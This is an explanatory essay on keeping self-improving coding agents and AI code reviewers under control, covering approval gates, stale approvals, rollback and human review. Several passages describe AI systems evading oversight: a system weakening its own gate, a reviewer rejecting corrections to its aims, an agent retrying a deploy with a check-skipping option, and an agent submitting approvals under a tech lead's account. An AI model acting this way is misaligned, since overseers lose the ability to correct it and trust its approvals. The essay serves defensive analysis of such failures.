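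They propose two gates to prevent this. A modification must keep the system within a family whose flexibility has a limit, which the team sets before looking at the validation data (cases kept apart from training). It must also reduce the measured error on those data by at least

2*ε* + *τ*,

where *ε* is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and *τ* is the real improvement the team wants. If *ε* is 1.5 percentage points and *τ* is one point, the measured error has to fall by at least four points. The old measurement could be 1.5 points too high and the new one 1.5 points too low, which leaves one point of real improvement. Halving *ε* takes about four times as many validation cases.

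With high probability, every accepted modification then reduces the true error by at least *τ*, so harmful drift in small steps can't happen. This also limits the number of modifications. If the true error starts at 30% and the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, the gates can accept at most 20 improvements of one percentage point each.

These are strong results, but their conditions are hard to meet. It would be difficult to calculate the VC dimension of everything a coding agent could turn itself into. The cases must also keep coming from the same distribution, and the gates must stay as they are or change only in ways that preserve the limit. Otherwise, Wang and colleagues write, a system under pressure to raise its utility may weaken its own gate. The team could make the gate impossible to edit, enforce it from outside, or put another gate in front of changes to it. The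 last option leads to a regress because the second gate needs protection too, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved that regress.

However, freezing the reviewer has a drawback. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that rigid improvement processes don't carry over well to new tasks or keep up as agents become more capable. They want agents to evaluate and adapt how they learn. The rule for choosing improvements may itself need improving. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a coding agent's benchmark score doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement, so a gate based only on scores can favour the wrong versions.

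I think the two positions are compatible if the team separates the reviewer from the process that replaces it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, lets its reviewer change but uses a fixed set of cases to choose the replacement. Someone still has to keep that set up to date.

### Old approvals under new rules

Even a reviewer that never changes can leave a system with approvals that are no longer valid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tested this with programs that check permissions before acting. The tasks covered login sessions, file access, approval for tools and user consent. Each series of edits began with a correct program. A language model then edited it repeatedly, usually to make it use fewer resources, and tests determined which versions could be used.

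One of these shortcuts resembles the faulty cache. The founder checks permission with the service before every action. The faster version stores the result and checks again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. This works until the service introduces delegated permission, where one person's access depends on a grant to someone else. If that grant ends, the user loses permission but the token's version number stays the same. The faster version then keeps acting without permission, while the founder's check still gives the correct result.

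The researchers kept a record of every action outside the program, so a program couldn't hide an unauthorised one. It also couldn't pass by refusing everything, because full correctness required it to complete the permitted work.

In the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited programs in 48 histories, using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system. The permission rules changed after eight edits. From the 20th edit on, one branch of each history kept using the scores that programs had earned under the old rules, while another tested all the stored programs again. These were the results after 60 edits:

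| Scores used to choose the program | Unsafe on the main tests | Fully correct on the main tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Fresh scores | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

In all 22 unsafe histories on the main tests, the archive already contained a correct program, but the system didn't choose it because the unsafe program had a better old score. When the researchers extended the search to 100 edits and kept using old scores, the same 22 unsafe programs were still in place. More editing didn't help because the problem was in how the system chose between versions.

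The three remaining failures show that fresh scores depend on which tests are run. The independent tests combined events in ways the main tests didn't, such as longer chains of grants and several tokens at once. Repeating the main tests would never have found these faults.

The number of unsafe programs also depended on which model did the editing. All 22 unsafe programs on the main tests came from GPT's histories. In another task, which used a real permission library called Casbin, the unsafe programs came from Sonnet's histories instead, in 12 of 24. Retesting the stored programs removed all of those too. A team therefore shouldn't assume that a model will avoid this problem because it did well on one task.

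In a separate experiment with 72 histories, the new check helped only when it tested the program that would actually run. This left no histories unsafe on the main tests and took about 23% more test runs per history. Testing only the program that the editor would start from left 22 histories unsafe, the same number as with no new check.

The same reasoning applies when a team replaces a reviewer. The old reviewer approved changes by its own standard, and some of those changes may fail the new reviewer's standard.

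### When every candidate fails

Finding a fault doesn't by itself stop the faulty program. In each round of Zhang and Wang's experiments, the editor proposed two new versions, and the system tested them along with the current one. A common rule is to keep the current version if nothing better passes, but this leaves the current version running even when it is the unsafe one.

The researchers compared this rule with a return to the founder, starting from 42 programs that had already failed. All three candidates failed in six cases with GPT as the editor and in eight with Sonnet. Keeping the current program restored safety in none of these 14 cases, and returning to the founder restored it in all of them. These results are expected, since an unsafe program stays unsafe if it isn't changed, and the founder had already passed under the same rules. The experiment is useful because it shows that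 all three candidates can fail even with capable editors.

With a weaker model, Qwen3 Coder, the system much more often kept running a program that had failed the tests. This happened in 346 rounds of a follow-up with 198 histories, and 345 of those rounds involved Qwen3 Coder.

A return to an earlier version is safe only if that version passes the current tests. After the change to delegated and similar permissions, Zhang and colleagues checked the last program in each of 72 histories that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 were unsafe, 15 were wrong in some other way, and only 37 were correct. In another test, a new requirement made every stored program invalid, including the founder. The right response was to pause until the editor produced a program that passed, which took one round in 23 histories and two in the other.

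The choice of version to repair also matters. When the original editors worked from the failed program, 14 of 42 histories were still unsafe after six rounds, compared with one when they worked from the founder. The choice made little difference for the stronger editors. GPT had no unsafe histories either way, while Sonnet had one when working from the failed program and none when working from the founder.

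These protections didn't remove the benefit of self-improvement. Across 288 histories, every final program was correct when the team either tested fully from the start or returned to versions that passed the current tests, and the programs cost about 43% less to run than the founding programs. When the team used weaker tests in the first three rounds and didn't return to such versions, the saving was 61%, but only 193 of the 288 programs were correct. These figures exclude the cost of testing, which can exceed the savings if the team replaces each version soon after adopting it.

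The main limit of this work is that the model making the edits and the process judging them both stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the test results are correct. If a system could modify its editor or its tests, passing the current tests might mean less with every round. The experiments show that approvals can go out of date even when the editor and the judging process are fixed, so they probably understate the problem for a system that modifies its own reviewer.

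### Undoing a change to the reviewer

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces rollback in self-improving systems to the success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which undid self-modifications that didn't lead to faster long-term reward. Suppose a system has earned two points an hour since it started and three an hour since modification A, but only 2.5 an hour since modification B. The algorithm would undo B and keep A. It judges a modification by everything that followed, including later modifications, so it can catch harm that wasn't visible at the time of approval.

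This depends on a reward that the modification can't affect. If B changed how the system counts points, the comparison would be meaningless. Another early system, EURISKO, modified its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules.

Rolling back a reviewer also doesn't undo what it approved. In the threshold example, the looser standard lets through 36 more bad changes a day. If the team notices after ten days and restores the old threshold, about 360 extra bad changes are still in the software. To find them, the team has to review again the changes approved under the looser threshold, which requires a record of which version of the reviewer approved each change.

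### A model that debugged its own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that staff used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers don't want, could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities.

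Anthropic judged that this wasn't a significant risk because it considers models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects that the company acknowledges the circularity but doesn't resolve it.

The objection has some force against the second reason, because a search for bad aims is weaker evidence if the model helped maintain the search tools. But the evidence isn't entirely circular, because the passage is about infrastructure for measuring capabilities, and the card also reports studies of the model's activations and tests by outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The first reason doesn't depend on these tests, though it is a general judgment about training and not a finding about this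 model.

Even a model with good aims can make a mistake in the code that scores its answers, and if that mistake raises the score, a busy team may have little reason to look for it. Anthropic warns that under tight deadlines, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic for publishing the detail but called for independent evaluators with real authority.

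### Approval when the system's aims are in doubt

A system's approval tells us little about its aims if a system with bad aims would approve too. How much an approval should change a team's mind follows from a simple rule:

odds of good aims after approval = odds before × (chance that a system with good aims approves / chance that one with bad aims approves).

Suppose a team is 90% confident that its model has good aims, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the model would approve the modification 95% of the time whether its aims were good or bad, the team should still be 90% confident after it approves. If a model with bad aims would approve only half the time, approval raises the odds to about 17 to 1, or 94%. Ordinary review works the same way, since approval means little if bad changes pass as often as good ones. The approval rate for a model with bad aims is hard to estimate, because the team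 would have to know how a system with unknown aims would behave.

A reviewer can have bad aims without planning to cause harm. For example, a reviewer whose training favoured finished tasks could sincerely approve a new rule that rewards them and reject one that requires an additional check before a task counts as finished. It would be judging by its present goals, as the realistic agent does. This protects the reviewer's goals from change, whether they are good or need correction.

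A rejection is therefore no more conclusive than an approval. The reviewer may reject a correction because it is badly written or because it conflicts with the reviewer's aims.

Making the reviewer more capable doesn't solve this problem, because greater ability would only help a system with the wrong aims pursue them. Running more sessions of the same model doesn't solve it either, because aims that come from training are the same in every session. A test with known answers shows that the reviewer can reach the right verdict on those cases, but it is evidence about the reviewer's aims only to the extent that a system with bad aims would have answered differently.

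The system's reasons can still be useful when its verdict isn't. If it objects that a new rule would skip the tests for one folder, anyone can open the file and check, whatever the system's motives. If it approves a modification to its own aims, or to the tests of those aims, without giving reasons, the team has nothing similar to check and should give the approval little or no weight.

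## Which changes should a person approve, and how much does that add?

A person should approve changes that could do serious harm, that rollback can't fully undo, or that alter the checks on later changes. For most other changes, a person's approval probably adds little, because agents now write more code than people can read closely. There is little direct evidence on how many faults people catch after a model has approved the code, so any estimate must rely partly on surveys, research on other kinds of automation, and simple arithmetic.

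### How the Claude Code team uses people

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, and the team that makes it no longer expects a person to read every line. Wang argues that a team should ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, would catch it. A typical change goes through these layers:

| Layer | What happens | If there is a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags common mistakes), and a second agent reads the diff in a fresh session | Claude can fix it before anyone else looks |
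| Continuous integration | Tests run on several platforms, along with checks of style, types and packaging | A failure blocks the merge |
| Code review | Several agents look for bugs, and others vote on each finding | Open findings block the merge |
| Security review | A separate pass looks for vulnerabilities | Open findings block the merge |
| Human approval | A classifier rates the risk and asks for no person, one or two | The change waits for the approvals |
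| Merge queue | The checks run again on the latest code with the change added | A failure keeps the change out |
| Gradual release | Anthropic's employees get the change first, then users of the latest version, then users of the stable version | The team switches the change off, corrects it or reverts it |

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and without more reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each request, how many comments they write and how long the request waits for them. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because repairs could take up the time saved on review.

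That one person can be the engineer who opened the request. This isn't quite self-review, since Claude usually wrote the code. Suppose an engineer asks for up to three retries and Claude allows only three attempts in total. The engineer knows what the request meant and may notice the misreading, while another session of Claude might share it. But if the engineer wrongly believes that user numbers are unique across companies, the request contains the mistake, and the engineer is unlikely to catch it when reviewing the code. The engineer also wants the work finished, and so may approve it too readily.

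According to paddo, changes to some parts of the code, including billing, the auto-updater and the CI files, always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The likely reasons are that a billing mistake costs customers money, a broken auto-updater could keep a fix or rollback from reaching users, and a change to the CI files could turn off a test that every later change should have to pass.

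The team has also had to limit its automated reviewers. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. As paddo describes it, the team turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the score. This is a sensible check on changes to the reviewer, although it covers only faults that somebody noticed.

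### Why the share of reverted changes may have fallen

Between June and September 2026, the team's merges more than doubled and the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. But there was no comparison group, such as a similar team that used the same models and kept its old review process, so the figures can't separate the effect of the review process from the effects of other changes that summer.

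The share of changes a team reverts can also fall while the number rises. If a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 5% of them, it reverts 50. If it later merges 2,000 and reverts 3%, the share is 40% lower, but the team reverts 60. The effect on users depends on the number and severity of failures, not the share.

Smaller pull requests could produce a similar fall. Suppose agents start to split each piece of work in two, so that the same code arrives in 2,000 requests instead of 1,000. If 50 of them still need a revert, the share drops from 5% to 2.5% even though the code is no better. The share also leaves out problems that the team fixes without a revert, such as by merging a correction or switching a feature off.

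Anthropic sells the review tools this account describes, so it has an interest in a good result, but it did publish some unflattering details. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the automated reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, and that the team acknowledges it still lacks one control. The article also reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. If so, the person who approves a risky change may have to judge its effects on code they have never read.

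Wang writes that a second purpose of code review is to spread understanding of the code across the team. Revert rates don't measure this, so a team could cut human review for a year with no visible harm and then find that nobody understands the billing code well enough to review it.

The team would get better evidence about the changes that no person reads by having someone closely audit a random sample of them. If a careful reviewer found no faults in 300 such changes, the true share of faulty ones would probably be below 1%, or below 2% if the reviewer catches only half of the faults. At 30,000 changes a day, 2% would be 600 faulty changes a day, so a company of that size would need a much larger audit.

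### Reading a day's changes

The table estimates how many people it would take to read the 30,000 changes that entered Anthropic's main code repository each day in September. The number depends on the average length of a change, which has to be a guess here. The table assumes that each person reads code for four hours a day at 200 lines an hour, the limit from the Personal Software Process.

| Average lines per change | Lines per day | Reading time | Readers needed |
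| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 600,000 | 3,000 hours | 750 |
| 50 | 1,500,000 | 7,500 hours | 1,875 |
| 100 | 3,000,000 | 15,000 hours | 3,750 |

Faster reading doesn't solve the problem. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites the study of reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers caught far fewer defects if their pace exceeded roughly 500 lines an hour, or if a single session covered more than 200 to 400 lines. Even at 500 lines an hour, reading changes of 50 lines each would take 750 full-time readers. In May, when 2,500 changes came in each day, reading them at the slower speed would have taken about 156 people, so close reading was already a large job before the summer's growth.

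Human review is limited by the number of qualified reviewers as well as by cost. At 200 lines an hour, an engineer can read a 50-line change in 15 minutes, which costs $25 if the engineer's time is worth $100 an hour. When Anthropic launched its Code Review service, it put the average price of an automated review at $15 to $25. But a company that needs a thousand more reviews this afternoon can run them with a model, and it can't hire a thousand more engineers who know its code.

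If people read only one change in 50, the load would be manageable, at 600 changes a day, or 150 hours of reading shared among about 38 people. How useful this is would depend on whether the team picks the right changes to read.

### Whether people catch what models miss

Most teams say that people still read AI-written code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. In many organisations, then, self-review by agents adds to human review rather than replacing it.

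The human review may not be very deep. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most (58%) said they grasp the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Reviewers in the last group add almost nothing, because CI has already run the tests. Those who grasp the intent can still catch a misread requirement, but they will probably miss a cache key that leaves out the company's identifier in one place out of six.

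Reviewers also lack information they need to focus on the right changes. Only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the system's architecture and how far a failure would spread. 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

These answers are opinions and don't measure how often reviewers miss problems. Someone who is very confident may be wrong, and someone who doubts their understanding may read more carefully. CodeRabbit also benefits if companies conclude that human review can't keep up. But the survey suggests that few companies could measure this, since only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs track no code review metrics at all.

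In 74% of cases, the survey's respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. These checks protect good changes from false alarms, but they don't catch bad changes that the tool failed to flag, because nobody looks at those. To lower the miss rate, people have to read at least some of the changes that the tool passed.

A controlled experiment in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives a further reason for caution. Participants who had an AI assistant for programming tasks that involved security wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant was far weaker than today's models, and the participants were writing code rather than reviewing a finished change. Even so, they had to decide which of its suggestions to accept,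 and often decided badly.

Automation bias is excessive trust in automated advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it did not report. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

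A "no issues found" message could affect a code reviewer in the same way. The reviewer may look less carefully when the model has missed something, so both would miss the same problems more often than their separate miss rates suggest. A team can reduce this risk by withholding the model's verdict until the reviewer has read the requirement and the diff and formed a view. The Cisco study led to similar advice about the author's explanation.

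Frequent requests for approval may also make people less attentive. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file, and users approve 93% of these prompts, according to an Anthropic figure reported by the technology blog gu-log (2026). The blog calls this security theatre. As with the similar figure for Kiro, the rate can't prove that, because most of the actions may have been harmless. But a long run of harmless requests gives people little reason to read the next one, which is a good argument for asking less often.

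Claude Code's auto mode takes that approach. A fixed list lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, and the user can allow other actions in advance. A model then reviews the rest. Anthropic gives the example of an agent whose deployment command failed a check, and which then retried with an option that skips the check. Auto mode blocks the retry because it could affect shared infrastructure. It also suspends some of the user's broader permissions, such as unrestricted use of the command line, because they would let an agent run any code without the model reviewing it.

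### Approvals that no person gave

A record of human approval doesn't always mean that a person made the decision. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated news article, describes a paper by Adam Manji, the technical lead at the financial technology startup Bashi AI. Manji audited the period in which the company required a second person to approve each merge. His GitHub account had approved 86 of his engineers' pull requests, and a coding agent had submitted all of those approvals.

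Of the 263 merges under that rule, 71 (27%) rested only on an approval of this kind. GitHub recorded each approval as Manji's own. He kept no record of which decisions he made and which he left to the agent, so even he couldn't later tell which were his.

These figures come from one company and don't show that the approved changes were bad. But the company thought a person had to approve each merge, and for more than a quarter of them it can't show that one did. Better reviewing by the agent wouldn't have fixed that. Pipeline Mag concludes that agents need their own accounts and shouldn't be able to change the settings that protect the code. It adds that GitHub already prevents the problem for its own Copilot agent, but not for other companies' agents that use a person's login.

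An openly labelled AI approval can weaken a human approval requirement too. In a project with two engineers, requiring one approval used to mean that the other engineer had looked at the change. Since September 2026, an administrator can let Copilot's approval satisfy that requirement. ryanvale (2026) points out in *AI 可以核准 PR 了，先別急著把它算進 Required Approval* ("AI can now approve PRs, but don't rush to count it as a required approval") that the green tick looks the same as before, although the agreement between the two people has changed.

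ryanvale recommends that teams start by having Copilot give only its opinion, and compare this with people's conclusions for different kinds of change. An overall accuracy figure could mislead, because ten correct verdicts on documentation don't make up for one wrong verdict on permissions. A team could then let the approval count in a project where mistakes do little damage and rollback is easy. Even there, ryanvale would keep a human owner for each change and refuse to merge if someone added code after the review.

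Responsibility is another weak point. In the LeadDev survey, 48% of respondents said the person who requested a change is accountable for it when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Only 14% named the person who approved it. If approvers don't expect to answer for a change, they have less reason to read it closely.

### Sending the risky changes to a person

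Reading fewer changes carefully can remove more faults than glancing at all of them. Suppose automated checks have let through 30 bad changes out of 1,000. Let *c* be the share of those 30 that reach a person, and *d* the share of bad changes that the person catches among those they read. The number left is then

30 × (1 − *cd*).

| What people read | *c* | *d* | Bad changes left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
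| A quick look at every change | 100% | 20% | 24 |
| A careful reading of the riskiest tenth | 60% | 50% | 21 |
| A careful reading of a random tenth | 10% | 50% | 28.5 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much the benefit of human review depends on which changes the person reads. If the classifier picks changes no better than chance, a person who carefully reads one change in ten removes only one or two of the 30 faults.

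Meta bases this choice on data from its own past changes. According to Zartis, a software consultancy, Meta trained a model on those changes and the incidents that followed them. The model gives each new change a Diff Risk Score, which estimates the probability that it will cause an incident. A system called RADAR combines this score with fixed rules and a review by a language model. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) adds that a change must pass tests, type checks and a linter as the final step before it goes in.

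Training a risk score on incidents has an advantage over asking a model how risky a change looks, because the score is based on what happened, not on the model's opinion. But it reflects only incidents that someone noticed and traced to a change. It may also underrate the risk of new kinds of change. A company that has just begun to let agents edit their own instructions has no history of incidents from such edits, so a low score would reflect missing data rather than low risk.

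Fixed rules about files are cruder and harder to get around. Vaughan gives a short script for OpenAI's Codex that blocks changes to folders for payments, logins, infrastructure and database migrations until a person has reviewed them, whatever an AI reviewer decided. A persuasive explanation can't change the outcome, since the script checks only the file's location. But dangerous code may be in a folder that nobody thought to list. The faulty cache key, for example, could be in a folder of general utilities.

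A team can combine the two methods. In *Claude Approvals: Should AI Approve Your Pull Requests?* (2026), the engineer Daine Mawer argues that classifiers should add reviewers and never remove them. If the rule for the billing folder requires two people, a low risk rating can't reduce that to one, but a high rating can add a human reviewer for a change to the utilities folder. A classifier's mistakes can then waste some reading time, but they can't weaken the rules the team chose.

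This is safer, but it saves less time. The Claude Code team avoids having people read most changes by letting a classifier exempt them from human review. Under Mawer's rule, the team would first have to list the parts of the code that need no human review by default.

Whether a particular change is worth a person's time depends on the expected damage. If *p* is the probability that the change is still bad after the automated checks, *d* the chance that a person would catch the fault, and *L* the damage it would do, then review pays for itself when

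*p* × *d* × *L* > cost of the review.

With *p* at 1%, *d* at 50% and a cost of $25, *L* has to exceed $5,000. A misplaced button costs far less than that, but charging customers twice could easily cost more.

Rollback reduces *L* but doesn't always bring it near zero. The damage is the harm per hour times the hours until someone turns the change off, plus whatever can't be undone. A broken page that costs $50 an hour and stays up for four hours costs $200. With the cache fault, rollback stops further leaks but can't take back the data that one company has already seen. The fault could also run for months before anybody noticed, since the program would appear to work.

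Harjot Gill, who heads CodeRabbit, makes a similar distinction. In Kerner's article, he recommends that changes to payments, access rights, database structure and shared interfaces be reviewed by an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who wrote them. CodeRabbit ships most low-risk changes without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, the company sends that engineer's changes to a human reviewer until their record improves.

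A similar rule could apply to models, with a separate record for each model and kind of change. A new version of a model shouldn't automatically inherit the old version's record, because it may make mistakes that the old one didn't.

### Rules for independent approval in other fields

Safety standards settled some of these questions long before language models wrote code. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, sorts software into five levels by how serious a failure would be, from catastrophic to no effect on safety. At the two most serious levels, someone other than the developer must verify that the source code meets its detailed requirements. At the middle level, the check is still required, but the developer may do it.

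The aviation standard also allows a tool to replace the second person. But if the team relies on the tool without checking its output, the tool generally has to pass a qualification process that shows it does its job. A language model would probably struggle to qualify, because it may give different verdicts on the same code and its developer can't list in advance the faults it will miss.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, specifies how independent the assessor should be from the developers. An independent person can judge whether the system is safe enough at the lowest level of required reliability, but an independent organisation must do so at the highest. Between those levels, the requirement depends partly on how complex and how new the design is. The reasoning resembles the case for a reviewer from another developer, since colleagues in one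 department may share training, assumptions and pressure to finish.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different solution for medical devices that use AI and need frequent updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the modifications it intends to make, the methods and tests it will use, the results a modification must achieve, and the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each one. People therefore approve the limits and tests in advance instead of approving every change.

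| Rule | What determines the level of approval | Who can approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code team | The classifier's risk rating and a list of sensitive files | Automated checks alone, or one or two people as well |
| GitHub | Settings that each project chooses | A reviewer other than the account that opened the request, including Copilot if an administrator allows it |
| DO-178C | How serious a failure would be | At the higher levels, someone other than the developer for many of the checks |
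| IEC 61508 | How reliable the safety system has to be | An independent person, department or organisation |
| FDA change plans | Whether the modification stays within the plan | The manufacturer within the plan, and the FDA for the plan itself |

GitHub's rule identifies people by their accounts, while the aviation and industrial safety standards are based on who did the work. An account that opens a pull request can't approve it, but one model can work through two accounts. The case of Bashi AI shows a slightly different form of this problem.

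The FDA's approach could suit an agent that modifies its own harness. A team might let the agent reword its tool descriptions without a person reading each edit, as long as its score on a held-out test doesn't fall and its permissions stay the same. A person would have to approve a new tool or wider access to files. However, the tests could miss harmful edits. If they measure how many bugs the agent fixes but not how it treats confidential data, an edit that makes it careless with that data could pass.

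### Changes to the approval rules

Even a one-line change to the approval rules deserves a person's attention. It may do no damage by itself, so a risk score based on past incidents could make it look harmless. But it can let through any number of later changes, and these can add up quickly, as in the earlier example of the falling threshold.

A manufacturer can make the modifications covered by an FDA-authorised plan on its own, but it generally has to go back to the agency to change the plan itself. Otherwise it could widen the plan's limits a little at a time and never ask again.

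Anthropic's Claude Approvals partly protects against an agent loosening the rules for its own changes. The team writes its rules in a policy file, and the software applies the strictest rule that matches a change. According to Anthropic, the software reads this file from the main copy of the code, not from the pull request under review, so a request that loosens the policy is still reviewed under the old one. Once someone merges the looser policy, though, it applies to every later request.

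The policy can also be less strict than it looks. A rule that requires one person's approval can count the author as that person, so nobody else has to review the change. If a rule requires no human approval, a bot's pull request can merge without any human involvement. Teams can also try out a policy in observe mode, where the software reports the result it would have enforced but normally doesn't block anything.

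Mawer objects that the permissive starter policy doesn't protect the files that steer agents. The `/ship` command that Osmani describes leaves some of these files for a person to commit, but that person may be the engineer who asked the agent for the edit, and may not have read it.

Under a stricter rule, any change to the policy file, the CI files, the reviewer's instructions or the agents' standing instructions would need approval from a person other than the engineer who requested it. These files change much less often than ordinary code, so this should add little reading. The team has to enforce the rule through settings and accounts that the agents can't use, or an agent could approve the change in that person's name.
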